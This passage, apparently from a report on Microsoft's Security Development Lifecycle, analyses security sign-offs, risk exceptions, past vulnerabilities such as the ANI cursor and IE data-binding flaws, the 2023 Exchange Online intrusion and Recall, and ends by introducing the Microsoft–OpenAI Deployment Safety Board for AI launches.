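| Renewal | A new request and a new approval if the old software is still in use after June 15 |

The expiry date gives the team two weeks to spare. If the new software is delayed until July, the vice president will have to decide again, and she will see that the team has missed its own deadline. If the exception had lasted for the life of the release, nobody would have had to tell her about the delay.

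### What a signature means

People use "sign-off" for three different acts: certifying that the work has been done, judging that the remaining risk is tolerable, and accepting responsibility for that risk. Accepting responsibility means agreeing to answer for the decision if it turns out badly.

A network engineer certifies that the travel site refuses logins from outside the company. A security reviewer judges the remaining risk tolerable until June 15, and the vice president accepts responsibility for it. Suppose a thief uses a stolen password in April to copy passport numbers. If he logged in from a café because the engineer's block had never worked, the certificate was false, and the reviewer's judgment may have been sound given what she knew. If he logged in from a desk inside the company, the certificate was true, but the reviewer had probably underestimated the danger. The vice president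 is accountable for the decision in both cases.

If one signature covers all three acts, it is much harder to work out afterwards what went wrong. The same problem can arise at other companies that name one official to approve a launch, as some AI developers do. A senior executive cannot personally check half a million fuzzing runs, and a tester who can check them has no authority to accept a risk on the company's behalf.

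Microsoft separated assessing a risk from accepting it more clearly for its internal applications than for its products. Under the 2006 procedure for internal applications, ACE identified and rated the risk, and the sponsoring organization's management accepted it. For products, the advisor both certified the work and decided whether a missed requirement was tolerable, unless the dispute went to executives. Microsoft did not say who was responsible for the risk after an advisor granted an exception. It may have been the product team's management, since Lipner and Howard wanted the people who wrote the software to stay responsible for its security.

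Microsoft's guide for customers on managing security risks divides the judgment among three groups. According to its introduction, *Chapter 1*, business owners explain what an asset is worth to the business, a security group estimates how likely an attack is, and a steering committee chooses the protections. This makes sense because a security specialist may know how easily someone could break into a sales database but not what a week without it would cost.

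Microsoft's documents assign these roles but describe no penalty for a signer whose judgment proves wrong, such as an advisor who grants a bad exception in good faith or an executive who overrules a good advisor. The 2012 guidance does warn of "very serious consequences" for teams that evade the review, for example by shipping without the proper signature. Microsoft may have dealt with errors of judgment in ordinary performance reviews, which it would not publish.

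A good reason not to punish every mistake is that an advisor who expected to lose her job over one bad exception would refuse nearly all of them, and teams would start hiding their problems from her. But if nothing happens to a signer who is repeatedly wrong, accepting responsibility means little beyond signing. A reasonable middle course would be to review exceptions after an attack and ask whether the signer had the relevant facts and took them seriously. The named signature and written reason would make this review possible.

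### Who benefits from shipping and who bears the harm

The person who accepts the risk often gains the most from taking it. A business-unit executive who ships on time gets the revenue and keeps promises to customers. If an attacker then exploits a flaw, much of the harm falls on customers, who lose data and working time and never saw the exception. Microsoft suffers too, as it did when Gartner told companies to stop using its web server, but that harm is uncertain and may come after the executive has moved to another job.

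This conflict was weaker for internal applications. If someone stole data from an internal sales database, Microsoft itself would bear much of the loss, although any customers whose data was in it would not have agreed to the risk. The second signature on critical flaws covered risks that extended beyond one organization. Microsoft could therefore leave more to the sponsoring manager of an internal application than to the head of a product group. For products, it also sent the escalation report to the executive responsible for security and privacy. That executive had less to gain from any particular release but still worked for the company that wanted to sell it, and the published procedure included nobody who represented only customers.

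Repeated waivers can also become routine, as the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) described at NASA. In July 1985, after a shuttle's booster rocket showed erosion on a backup seal, booster project manager Lawrence Mulloy placed a launch constraint on later flights, meaning that they should not launch unless someone waived it. He then waived it six times in a row. Neither the head of the final readiness review nor the shuttle program's manager knew of the constraint or the waivers when they cleared Challenger to fly. A booster seal failed during the launch on January 28, 1986, and all seven crew members died. The commission concluded that the waivers appeared to have come "at the expense of flight safety", and that no system had forced all levels of management to consider them. It also found that managers at Thiokol, which built the boosters, had overruled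 their engineers, who advised against launching, to accommodate a major customer.

Expiry dates and rising levels of approval are meant to limit both problems. When an exception expires, a manager has to decide again and can check whether the team has kept to its repair plan. Sending serious or long exceptions to senior managers takes the decision away from the person with the closest deadline. A senior manager also has more to lose from an attack that damages the whole company, and may have seen similar requests from other teams.

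Expiry dates are probably a weaker safeguard than escalation. Mulloy seems to have waived the constraint one flight at a time, so he had six chances to reconsider, and each safe flight may have made the next waiver easier to sign. NASA needed someone above him to see the waivers. Microsoft's rule that more severe risks go to more senior managers comes closer to providing that, as long as someone has rated the severity honestly.

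Under the 2009 rules for teams working in sprints, a team could in principle cover six months with thirteen two-week exceptions, all approved by its own security champion, although a single six-month request might have gone to senior management. The advisor could prevent this by refusing to lower the severity, but Microsoft did not tell advisors to count earlier exceptions. Microsoft's current procedure requires a new approval when an exception expires, but the company does not say that the new approver must be more senior than the last. Requiring a more senior signature for each renewal would close most of this gap. It would also give the first approver a reason to insist on a realistic repair plan, since a superior would see the renewal request if the plan failed.

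## What the review caught and what it missed, 2003 to 2008

Microsoft judged the SDL mainly by counting its own security bulletins, which are notices to customers about a flaw in a released product and how to fix it. If the SDL worked, products built under it should have needed fewer and less serious bulletins than earlier products.

### Fewer bulletins after release

Windows Server 2003 was the first version of Windows that Microsoft built using most of the SDL's tasks. Lipner and Howard compared it with Windows 2000, which Microsoft had built without those tasks. They counted the Critical and Important security bulletins in the year after each release. Naraine gives the totals as 62 for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003.

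For SQL Server 2000, a database, and Exchange 2000, a mail server, Lipner and Howard counted bulletins for equal periods before and after each product's service pack, which contained the repairs from its team's security push. The periods were 24 months on each side for SQL Server and 18 months for Exchange. Howard had already published totals for somewhat different periods in a post for Microsoft in the spring of 2004. Naraine writes that the numbers for these two products were the same as for Windows, which is probably a mistake, since Howard's totals are far smaller.

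| Product and period | Before | After | Fall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003, first 320 days | 40 | 9 | 78% | Howard's post |
| Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003, first year | 62 | 24 | 61% | Naraine |
| SQL Server 2000, 15 months on each side of the service pack | 13 | 3 | 77% | Howard's post |
| Exchange 2000, 21 months on each side of the service pack | 7 | 1 | 86% | Howard's post |

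The two Windows rows are hard to reconcile. Windows Server 2003 went on sale in April 2003, so its first 320 days ended in early March 2004. If both rows count the same thing, Microsoft issued 15 serious bulletins for the product in the last six weeks or so of its first year, after issuing 9 in the ten months before. Patches released in April 2004 may explain part of the jump. *Security holes force firms to rethink coding processes* (Messmer, 2004) reports that Microsoft issued 14 patches in a single week that month, and some of the holes were in Windows Server 2003. The later totals may also count individual flaws, since one bulletin can cover several. In an interview that Microsoft (2005) published that November, Howard said that Windows Server 2003 had 63 percent fewer critical or important "vulnerabilities" in its first year, which looks like the same comparison in a different unit.

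IIS 6, the new version of the web server that Code Red attacked in 2001, had a very good record. Lipner and Howard report one security bulletin for it in two years, for a component that Windows did not install by default.

Howard made a broader claim in *How Do They Do It?*, that following the SDL reduced security defects by about 50 to 60 percent. He gave no method, period or list of products. The figure is in line with the fall for Windows over a full year, but it is not separate evidence.

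Microsoft made similar claims for Windows Vista, which went on sale to the public in January 2007. In an article on Vista's security, Microsoft said Vista was on track to have about 50 percent fewer vulnerabilities than Windows XP Service Pack 2, although it contained more code. A Microsoft analyst named Jones also compared Vista with its competitors over the first six months after release. According to Visual Studio Magazine's *Vista Has Fewest Vulnerabilities at 6-Month Mark* (2007), he counted 145 fixed vulnerabilities in Ubuntu, a version of Linux, 60 in Apple's Mac OS X, and fewer in Vista than in either.

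Comparisons between companies are weaker evidence than comparisons between versions of one product, because a company that quietly repairs the flaws its own staff find will appear safer than one that announces every repair. Some readers told Howard that the Vista result was a fluke. He answered in a 2008 post for Microsoft that vulnerabilities had fallen in other products too, including SQL Server. This is a reasonable answer to those readers, but it does not address differences in how companies count vulnerabilities.

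### Why the counts cannot isolate the review

Exchange had the largest percentage fall in the table, and it had no final security review. Bekker (2002), in *Exchange 2000 SP3 Posted*, reports that Microsoft released the service pack on July 24, 2002, after an eight-week code review that found vulnerabilities, insecure permissions and insecure default settings. The first final security review began late that year. The SQL Server service pack followed in January 2003, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *SP3 Posted for SQL Server 2000* (2003). Lipner and Howard say it had a security push but do not mention a final review. Windows Server 2003 is therefore the only product in the table that clearly had a final security review.

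Even for Windows, Microsoft had changed many things at once. Howard's 2004 post lists training, threat models, security pushes, code scanning, penetration testing and compiler improvements, among others. Microsoft also made the default settings safer. According to its *Development Impacts of Security Changes in Windows Server 2003*, one of the first steps was to turn off less commonly used services, and Windows no longer installed the web server by default.

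Safer defaults can reduce the number of serious bulletins without removing any flaws. If a service is off on most computers, a flaw in it endangers fewer customers and may receive a lower rating. Lipner and Howard's Windows comparison covered only Critical and Important bulletins, so it would not have counted a flaw whose rating dropped to Moderate.

The default settings are also the only result that Lipner and Howard credit to the final review itself, so the reviewers may have helped lower the count for Windows Server 2003. But developers had been turning services off since early in the project, and Lipner and Howard do not separate the reviewers' changes from the developers'. In an interview quoted in Microsoft's *Q&A* (2010), Lipner said the SDL's biggest benefit was fewer exploitable flaws, which he still attributed both to more secure code and to exposing less of it to attack.

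To measure the effect of the final review alone, Microsoft would have needed two groups of similar products developed with the same security work, with only one group going through the review. Its policy covered about 90 percent of its products, which left few for comparison. The number of flaws the reviewers found and the number of releases they delayed would also have helped, but Lipner and Howard give neither.

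The counts are small as well. Two more bulletins for Exchange after the service pack would have reduced its fall from 86 percent to 57 percent. All the numbers in the table also came from Microsoft, which had to re-rate the older bulletins because it had introduced the Important level after Windows 2000 came out. In Microsoft's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004), Howard told critics that the company had applied the same rules to both products. That was the right approach, but Microsoft had a stake in the result.

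One bias, however, probably makes the table understate the improvement. The first year of Windows 2000 ended before the worms of 2001, and fewer people may have been looking for flaws in Microsoft's products then. Researchers found fewer serious flaws in Windows Server 2003 even though they may have examined it more closely.

Lipner and Howard also describe a test that avoids this problem. Microsoft took flaws that outsiders had reported in older software and checked whether they would work against versions still in development. For Windows XP Service Pack 2, security changes that Microsoft had already planned eliminated a significant number of them. This comparison is fairer because it uses the same flaws on both versions. But Lipner and Howard give no count, and the test measures the new design without showing what part, if any, a final review played in it.

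The paper says it was "premature" to make conclusive claims for the SDL, but later says the SDL was meeting its ultimate test. The SDL as a whole probably did reduce serious flaws, because the falls were large and appeared in several products. These figures give no good way to estimate the final review's share of that reduction.

### The animated cursor flaw of 2007

Windows lets a web page replace the mouse pointer with an animation stored in a cursor file. In late March 2007, attackers were using malformed cursor files to take over computers. *Microsoft Windows Animated Cursor Buffer Overflow* (2007), an alert from US-CERT, the American government's computer emergency team, listed Windows 2000, XP, Server 2003 and Vista as affected. Microsoft released a fix, MS07-017, in early April.

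The flaw was a *buffer overflow*, in which a program copies more data into a space in memory than the space can hold and overwrites the memory next to it. An attacker who chooses the extra data carefully can make the computer run his own instructions. Each cursor file has a record labeled "anih" that describes the animation, and the flaw appeared when a file contained a second "anih" record.

Fuzzing should have found the ANI bug. According to Computerworld's *Microsoft explains how the ANI bug got baked into Vista*, Microsoft had fuzz-tested the cursor code as the SDL required, but none of the test files had a second "anih" record. In the method Howard describes, a tool corrupts valid files. The tool can damage a file's only "anih" record in thousands of ways without adding another.

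A ban on dangerous functions also missed the flaw. While developing Vista, Microsoft banned functions such as strcpy, which copies text without checking whether it will fit. Howard recounts in Microsoft's *How did THAT security vulnerability slip through?* that the company replaced more than 140,000 calls with safer ones. But the ban did not cover memcpy, which copies a stated number of bytes. It can be just as dangerous when that number comes from a file an attacker wrote, even though it looks safer because the programmer has to give it a length.

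Howard pointed out that the cursor code was already in Windows 2000, before the SDL existed. The code's age explains where the flaw came from better than it explains why nobody found it, since security pushes and threat models were supposed to cover old code too. A commentator in Datamation's *Stakes are high for Vista security* argued that fuzzing should have caught the flaw, and noted that someone had reported a similar one earlier. That report should also have prompted reviewers to ask about similar flaws during the final review.

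Vista had other defenses to limit the harm from flaws that testing missed, but several failed to stop this attack. One, a check the compiler adds to detect overwritten memory, did not protect the cursor code. That code also had an exception handler, which catches an error so that the program can continue. As eWeek's *Microsoft to Fix Development with Lessons Learned from ANI* explains, this could help an attacker, presumably because a failed attempt did not crash the program and the attacker could try again.

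eWeek reports that Microsoft afterwards replaced the compiler check, updated its fuzzing tools and considered removing at least one risky function that had escaped the earlier ban. Computerworld quotes a critic who called the changes cosmetic. That description would fit adding one more cursor file to the tests, but a better compiler check or a longer list of banned functions can prevent flaws in code unrelated to cursors.

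### The Internet Explorer flaw of 2008

In December 2008, attackers began exploiting a flaw in *data binding*, a feature of Internet Explorer that connects parts of a web page to a source of data. For example, it can fill a table from a list of products. US-CERT's *Microsoft Internet Explorer Data Binding Vulnerability* (2008) warned that an attacker could run programs with the user's rights by persuading the user to view a malicious page or email.

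The flaw went undetected for at least nine years, according to IT World Canada's *Microsoft blames own developers 9-year-old Internet Explorer bug*. CERT/CC, an American center that coordinates reports of software flaws, found it in Internet Explorer 6 and later versions, including a test version of Internet Explorer 8. The flaw therefore remained in the browser for more than four years after the SDL became compulsory.

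Howard called it a "time-of-check-time-of-use" flaw, in which a program checks something and then acts on the result when it is no longer true. Suppose a program counts ten items in a list and then processes ten items. If something removes an item after the count, the program will run past the end of the list and use memory that may now hold something else.

The Register's *Redmond security guru explains IE vuln miss* (2008) gives Howard's explanation of why training, code review and fuzzing did not expose the flaw. Microsoft taught its developers about time-of-check flaws and about misuse of memory, but not about flaws that combine the two, which are hard to spot in code review. Fuzzing could have found the flaw in theory, but Microsoft had no fuzz test for this code. Random data would probably not have triggered the flaw anyway, because the test had to include several data-binding elements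 with the same identifier.

Windows' built-in defenses helped only to a limited extent. The Register reports that defenses in Vista and Windows Server 2008 reduced the danger, while Softpedia's *IE8 and IE7 Mitigations Failed Against the MSHTML DLL Critical Exploits* quotes Howard saying that "only a couple came into play". Both accounts can be true if a few defenses made attacks on the newest systems harder and the rest had no effect.

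Microsoft released the emergency repair, MS08-078, on December 17, at least eight days after attacks began. The repair included more than 300 separate updates, according to Softpedia, because Microsoft had to fix every supported version of the browser. The company's security testers planned to change their methods to look more closely for this kind of flaw.

### What a pass meant

A conscientious security advisor could have approved the cursor code, because the SDL required fuzz testing and the records would have shown that the team had done it. To object, the advisor would have had to notice that the test files lacked a second "anih" record, or think of testing for one. Passing the final review meant that a team had done the required work, apart from any exceptions, but that work could still miss a serious flaw.

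The requirements also reflected the attacks that Microsoft knew about when it wrote them. Office 2003 is an example, although it shipped just before the first version of the SDL. According to Microsoft's *Securing existing code*, the Office team removed older, unsafe functions and held its code to a much higher standard on one scanning tool than the SDL initially required. The product had very few security bulletins for two years. Then attackers turned to methods that had barely been developed when it shipped, and the team's earlier work did not protect against them.

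Office 2003 is another reason to be cautious about the bulletin counts. Anyone who judged it by its first year, as Lipner and Howard judged Windows Server 2003, would have missed the problems that came later.

The cursor flaw, however, was a buffer overflow, one of the best-known kinds of software flaw, and Microsoft had built scanning tools to find them. New methods of attack therefore do not explain why it was missed. The testers knew the general problem but had not tried the kind of file that triggered it. They needed more varied test files, or someone who knew the cursor format well enough to ask what a second header would do. A longer list of known flaws would not have helped much.

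### Learning from flaws after release

Adrian Stone, who managed Microsoft's response to the cursor flaw, wrote that people outside the company regularly asked him why the SDL had not caught it in Vista. In *SDL Lessons learned from MS07-017*, he replied that a security response does not necessarily mean the SDL has failed, because preparing to respond is part of the process. He argued that software can only be as secure as its makers know how to make it at the time, and that threats may later change in ways nobody could have predicted.

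Lipner and Howard had taken the same position two years before the cursor attacks. They doubted that developers would ever ship software free of vulnerabilities, and they expected attackers to find new methods even if developers did. The SDL therefore required each product team to prepare for reports of flaws and then examine what had caused them. Depending on what it found, Microsoft might fix a single mistake, update its scanning tools or review the code of a whole subsystem.

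According to Howard, dedicated staff wrote a report on each flaw that recorded whether the mistake was in the design or the code and whether other versions had it too. They also asked which tests and tools could have found it, and whether Microsoft needed to change its training, tools or process. The company used the answers when it next revised the SDL.

If a compiler flag could have exposed a flaw, for instance, Microsoft could require every later product to use it, and future security advisors would have a specific item to check. The final review could therefore improve even after it had failed to stop a bad release, provided that someone outside the company or an attacker revealed what it had missed.

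Microsoft also published some of its findings, which let outsiders judge whether its remedies matched its mistakes. In October 2008, two months before the Internet Explorer emergency, Howard explained another miss, MS08-067, in a post excerpted in CGISecurity's *Why Microsoft's SDL Missed MS08-067 in their own words* (2008). He wrote that if one part of the SDL missed a bug, another part should in theory catch it, and that the SDL also required defenses because it would never catch everything. Dark Reading's *Has Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing Got Us Anywhere?* praised this openness and noted that few vendors admit their process missed a flaw.

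Learning from flaws after release leaves people already using the product at risk. The security company Determina had reported the cursor flaw to Microsoft confidentially. Reavey (2007), in *An inside look into building and releasing MS07-017*, says the repair took three months to develop and release, with testing taking the most time. Microsoft released the repair within five days of learning about the attacks, but customers were already in danger by then.

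Stone was right that one flaw does not prove the SDL had failed. But his argument could be used to excuse almost any flaw, so one further test is whether Microsoft kept making the same kind of mistake. By that test, its results were mixed. Triggering the cursor flaw required a file with a repeated record, and triggering the Internet Explorer flaw required a page with repeated identifiers. Microsoft updated its fuzzing tools after the cursor flaw, but some twenty months later it still had no fuzz test for the code that contained the Internet Explorer flaw.

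## From one final review to continuous checks, 2008 to 2026

The final security review came at the end of a project, but by 2008 some of Microsoft's projects had no end. Sullivan's *Agile SDL* described web teams that might release an update every Friday afternoon and start on new features every Monday morning, indefinitely.

By then the SDL contained more than 80 requirements and recommendations. The SQL Server team had two or three years between versions to complete them. Over three years, that is about one every two weeks. Most web applications had a cycle of two or three weeks, and some of Microsoft's online services had a one-week cycle. A team on a three-week cycle would have had to complete about 27 a week. Sullivan conceded that even a team that managed this would have had little time left to build anything new.

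### Tasks for every sprint, and tasks that could wait

These teams practiced *agile development*, in which a team designs, builds and tests a few features at a time in short sprints. Microsoft's Sullivan told an interviewer in 2009 that the company would keep every requirement for them, because each had been shown to prevent or reduce vulnerabilities. Microsoft sorted the requirements by how often a team had to meet them. The table gives the rules it published in June 2009.

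| Kind of task | When it was due | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Every sprint | Before each release | Update the threat model for new features; run the code scanners; keep banned functions out of new code |
| Bucket | One task from each of three groups in every sprint, with no task left for more than six months | Fuzz the code that reads files; check the encryption; update the list of emergency contacts |
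| One-time | One month to one year after the project began | Name a security expert (one month); write a threat model of the existing product (three months); adopt the latest compiler (one year) |

Sullivan gives two reasons for making a task compulsory in every sprint. The first was the harm it prevented, so a requirement that would have stopped a flaw exploited by a major worm almost certainly went on the list. The second was how easily a team could automate it. Requiring a setting that Microsoft's web software switched on by default took almost no effort each time. Threat modeling took a lot of effort and was hard to automate, but Microsoft required it in every sprint anyway because design flaws take so much work to repair later.

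The three buckets covered testing, design review and emergency planning. Teams chose which task to take from each. In Sullivan's 2008 version, they had to complete every bucket task at least once a year, and Microsoft cut this to six months in 2009. Teams with long sprints could therefore have to do more than one task from a bucket per sprint. For example, nine of the required testing tasks applied to programs written in languages such as C++. A team with two-week sprints could finish all nine in 18 weeks by doing one per sprint. A team with 60-day sprints had only three sprints in six months, so it had to do three tasks in each.

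In *SDL-Agile Requirements*, the 2012 version of its rules, Microsoft accepts that teams could temporarily skip some requirements for some releases. Suppose a team fuzzes its file-reading code in early January and adds a reader for a new file type in February. It could release the new reader every two weeks until July without fuzzing it. Sullivan argued that fuzzing would not find enough flaws to be worth doing every sprint. That is probably true of code that has hardly changed, but an attacker would try a new file reader first.

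The one-time tasks also let agile teams release software without an emergency plan. The original SDL required a plan before release, but an agile team had six months to write one and might release a dozen versions to the public in that time.

### Smaller threat models and a shorter final review

An agile team had to model only the features and design changes in the current sprint. A team that adopted the process for an existing product first wrote a basic model of the riskiest parts, such as connections open to strangers and stores of personal data.

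Microsoft illustrated this with an invented team working in four-week sprints. Two members who have never built a threat model read a book chapter and some blog posts, then build one for the sprint's features. They find that an attacker might be able to read a database of users' names and IP addresses. The team adds two urgent repair tasks and postpones four features to make room. One developer spends three days rewriting the code that uses the database.

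Such small models can leave out threats that arise only when a new part is combined with an old one. A team that examines its own change for two weeks may never look at the old part, especially if another team owns it.

An agile team could ask for an exception from a single requirement. It could also ask to skip a whole bucket for up to six months, but this needed approval from at least a senior manager. Microsoft's *Applying SDL Tasks to Sprints*, also from 2012, kept these rules and replaced the numbered severity levels with names such as Moderate and Important.

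The final security review now took place at the end of every sprint. The security advisor had to confirm only five things:

- the team had completed every task due in each sprint;
- it had completed at least one task from each bucket;
- no bucket task had waited more than six months;
- no one-time task was past its deadline;
- no open security flaw exceeded the limit set by the bug bar.

An approved exception could substitute for any of the first four. Microsoft expected the advisor to read the threat models, but most of the remaining work was checking dates and records. The advisor no longer had to interview the team or reopen flaws the team had dismissed. Those steps had been the parts of the original review most likely to reveal bad judgment, and the hardest to repeat every two weeks.

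The agile rules were stricter in one respect, because the every-sprint tasks applied to alpha and beta versions, which the original SDL had exempted from its security requirements. A lack of training could also block a release, since a sprint failed if more than 20 percent of the team had not taken a security course in the past year.

### Continuous checks beside a final review

In a 2024 history of the SDL, Microsoft called the final security review "a great advancement" for a time when products came out every two or three years. Cloud services now ship daily or several times a day, and Microsoft says the SDL "continuously measures security throughout the development lifecycle".

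Microsoft still describes a final review in the compliance pages that explain its controls to customers. According to its *Security development and operations overview*, new features and "material changes" go through a final security and privacy review before release. *Learn how security and privacy reviews support secure deployment* covers only online services and applies the reviews to "new builds" (new versions of the assembled software). A security manager and a privacy manager each verify that the team has completed every required task. For a new service, they also confirm that Microsoft's response staff can monitor it around the clock.

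These accounts are compatible if the continuous checks cover every change and the final review covers the larger ones. In effect, Microsoft has added many small gates before the final review. When a developer submits code, automated tools scan it for common flaws and for passwords left in it. Another person must also read the code and can reject it. The developer has to fix what the tools find before a build can pass the security review.

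The small gates catch a mistake within hours, while the author still remembers the code. Fatigue and pressure to ship on time don't affect a scanner, but it finds only what someone has programmed it to look for. Microsoft's tests missed the animated cursor flaw for a similar reason.

Microsoft does not define on the page what counts as a material change. Twenty small changes, none of them material, could together alter who can read a customer's mail. AI developers face a similar question when they update a model repeatedly after launch. It also seems unlikely that two managers could examine several builds a day in any depth, so they probably rely heavily on results the tools have already recorded.

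### A sign-in flaw in a product already on sale

All these checks apply when somebody changes the software, but some of Microsoft's most damaging security decisions in this period concerned products and systems already in use.

In 2016 Andrew Harris, a Microsoft employee who responded to attacks on its most sensitive customers, began investigating an intrusion at an American technology company. ProPublica reported in 2024 that the investigation led him to a weakness in Active Directory Federation Services, a program that let employees sign in once and then use nearly everything they needed. The program issued digital passes, called *tokens*, and signed them with a secret key. An attacker who broke into a customer's own server could copy the key, forge tokens and enter the customer's cloud services as any employee, leaving almost no trace.

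Harris reported this to the Microsoft Security Response Center, the group that decides which reported flaws the company must fix. The center declined to act. Its staff argued that an attacker would first have to control the customer's server, and that this was the "security boundary". Former employees told ProPublica that the term had no formal definition at the time.

Harris then asked the managers of the sign-in products to tell customers to turn off single sign-on until Microsoft had a permanent fix. By his account, they agreed that the problem was serious but refused. A product manager told him that a warning would alert attackers, that the change would disrupt federal employees who signed in with smart cards, and that it could hurt Microsoft's chances of a huge Pentagon contract. Harris recalled him calling it "a business decision, not a technical one".

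The security company CyberArk published the technique in 2017, and Harris raised it again without success. He left in August 2020. Four months later, news broke of the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers used the weakness to steal data from several federal agencies. Microsoft then advised customers to turn off the feature.

Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings, but said its assessment had "received multiple reviews and was aligned with the industry consensus". A CyberArk researcher's account gives this some support. He said that when his company described the weakness to a private group of about ten security researchers, the others were dismissive. Harris now works for a competitor, and the details of his talks with the product managers come mainly from him, although three former colleagues remembered him complaining about the decision at the time.

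No release gate applied to this decision, because customers already had the product. A final review of a later version could have reopened it, since reviewers under the original SDL looked at the flaws a team had rejected. But a reviewer who accepted the response center's idea of a security boundary would have had no rule to cite against the product team. Clearer rules on the boundary, and a warning to customers while they waited, would have helped more than another review before release.

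The case also exposes a gap in the SDL's escalation process, which covered disputes between a product team and its security advisor. Harris was not the advisor, and he appealed to a vice president who oversaw both the security division of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and the response center that had turned him down. "There's no place to go," he told ProPublica. Nate Warfield, who worked at the response center, said that people in Azure were promoted for releasing features, not for fixing security flaws. A reviewer can do little about those incentives unless someone senior is willing to lose a sale.

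### The Exchange Online intrusion of 2023

In May and June 2023, hackers whom investigators linked to the Chinese government broke into accounts on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. They read mail from 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The department discovered the intrusion itself, using a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid extra.

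*Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concludes that the intrusion, which required two failures at Microsoft, "was preventable and should never have occurred". The Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of government officials and private experts, conducted the review for the American government.

The hackers had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Companies normally replace such keys regularly so that a stolen one soon stops working. Microsoft had automated this for business customers but still replaced consumer keys by hand, and infrequently. In 2021 the manual process contributed to a major cloud outage, and Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys. It had no system to warn anyone that a key was getting old. The 2016 key, which Microsoft had meant to retire in March 2021, still worked two years later.

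A consumer key should not have given access to government mailboxes. It did because the software that checked tokens accepted both consumer and business keys for some applications, including mail. Customers had asked for one place to look up the valid keys for both kinds of account, and Microsoft provided it without adequately updating that software.

A release gate could not have prevented the first failure, because stopping the replacement of keys was an operating decision that required no software release. An exception with an expiry date would have suited that decision much better. Someone could have approved a three-month pause, for example, and would then have had to explain in the summer of 2021 why the automated replacement was not ready. The Board does not mention any record of such an exception.

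The second failure came from a software change, which a review before release is meant to check. The Board does not report whether anyone reviewed the change or what they concluded. A reviewer who asked which keys each application would accept could have found the flaw. But a threat model limited to one sprint can easily miss this kind of flaw, because the new list of keys was dangerous only in combination with older software elsewhere. If Microsoft had caught the flaw, the hackers could still have read consumer mail, but not the State Department's.

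Microsoft had investigated 46 theories but still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key when the Board finished its work. In September 2023 the company published a probable explanation. It soon realized that it had no evidence for an essential part of that explanation, but did not publicly correct it until March 2024.

The Board blamed a corporate culture that "deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management". It quoted Gates's 2002 instruction to choose security over features and concluded that Microsoft had "drifted away from this ethos". It also compared Microsoft with Google, Amazon and Oracle, which had protections that Microsoft lacked. The comparison makes it harder to argue that the attack was too sophisticated for anyone to stop.

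The Board advised Microsoft to consider giving security priority over feature work until it had made substantial improvements. It also said the company should always assess and address security risks before deploying new features. Microsoft's compliance pages describe almost the same rule as existing practice. The Board's findings suggest that reviews had not determined which work received money and staff. A reviewer who sees one feature at a time can't easily notice that nobody has paid to replace an old key system.

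### Recall, a launch that Microsoft stopped

In May 2024, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded to the Board's report by telling employees to "do security" if they had to choose between it and another priority. Later that month, on May 20, Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that takes frequent screenshots and lets the user search them. It planned to offer a preview on a new line of laptops from June 18.

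Researchers who tried early copies found that Recall stored the text from these pictures in a database that malware on the computer could read. On June 7, Microsoft announced that it would keep Recall off unless the user turned it on, encrypt the database, and require users to prove their identity. On June 13, it removed Recall from the launch and said that volunteer testers would get it first. Most owners of the new laptops did not get it until April 2025.

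Of these cases, Recall was most clearly suited to a release gate, because the feature was new, the launch date was known, and the flaw was in the design. Any threat model of a program that records everything on a screen should begin with who else could read the recording, and information disclosure was already one of the six STRIDE categories.

Microsoft did not say whether an internal review had approved the original design. If one had, the reviewers had either missed an obvious threat or judged it tolerable. If the review was still to come, Microsoft had announced a launch date before knowing whether the feature was fit to ship. The company did stop the launch five days before the planned date, as a release gate should allow, but only after outsiders had shown what was wrong. The "preview" label should not have made much difference, because buyers would have used these laptops for banking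 and private messages from the first day.

### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft had started a company-wide security program, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, before the Board reported. In *Securing our future* (April 2025), Microsoft put the work so far at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers for 11 months and called it the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* disputes that claim because Microsoft did not halt development of its main products as it had in 2002. Whether Microsoft halted development is a fair measure of how much it was willing to delay, but halting work on Windows would not have replaced an old signing key.

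The initiative also changed who is accountable for security. Microsoft announced in May 2024 that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress in security. It also appointed deputy chief information security officers for different parts of the company. Microsoft says in its July 2026 update, *Securing our future*, that it holds people accountable through these deputies and a central register of risks.

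Linking pay to security responds to Warfield's complaint more directly than another review would. But the 2024 announcement covered only the most senior leaders, and the product managers who turned Harris down ranked well below them. The register could help with problems like the unreplaced key. If someone had recorded the 2021 pause in it with an owner and a date, a deputy could have seen that the date had passed.

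Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives that have reached their target, three that are nearly complete and twelve that have made significant progress. It also reports that 99.97 percent of the company's user-device pairs are protected by sign-in methods that resist phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving up a password. Default settings stop 83 percent of the company's *pipelines*, the automated systems that assemble and release software, from fetching components from unapproved sources.

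These figures come from Microsoft and measure how widely it has applied a protection, not how often attackers succeed. They are still useful, because when a protection is missing from a known share of systems, a manager can be told to add it. Based on the July figures, about one pipeline in six could still fetch unapproved components.

Microsoft also concludes that protections last only when it validates them continuously, and warns against relying on periodic audits. The Exchange intrusion supports this, since the 2016 key became more dangerous each year that nobody replaced it, while the software around it could have passed every review. The company has built an AI system that examines a cloud service's code, identity settings, network and running state together to find weaknesses that appear only in combination. Microsoft's engineers confirmed more than 90 percent of its findings, so it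 raises few false alarms, but that figure doesn't measure how many weaknesses it misses.

Continuous validation can reveal an old key, but someone still has to decide whether to replace it and risk another outage. Microsoft does not say in its July 2026 summaries whether a deputy can stop a release or overrule a business unit that prefers to accept the risk.

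## The launch rules AI developers wrote for themselves, and the laws that followed

Microsoft helped to build one of the first release gates for AI models. In 2021 it set up a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI, a company it had invested in. According to Microsoft's statement for the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit, the two companies had agreed on *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which a developer must take extra precautions. A model that reached one had to go to the board before its first release, with a record of how staff had identified, measured and reduced its risks. OpenAI told the same summit that the board approved launches by either company.

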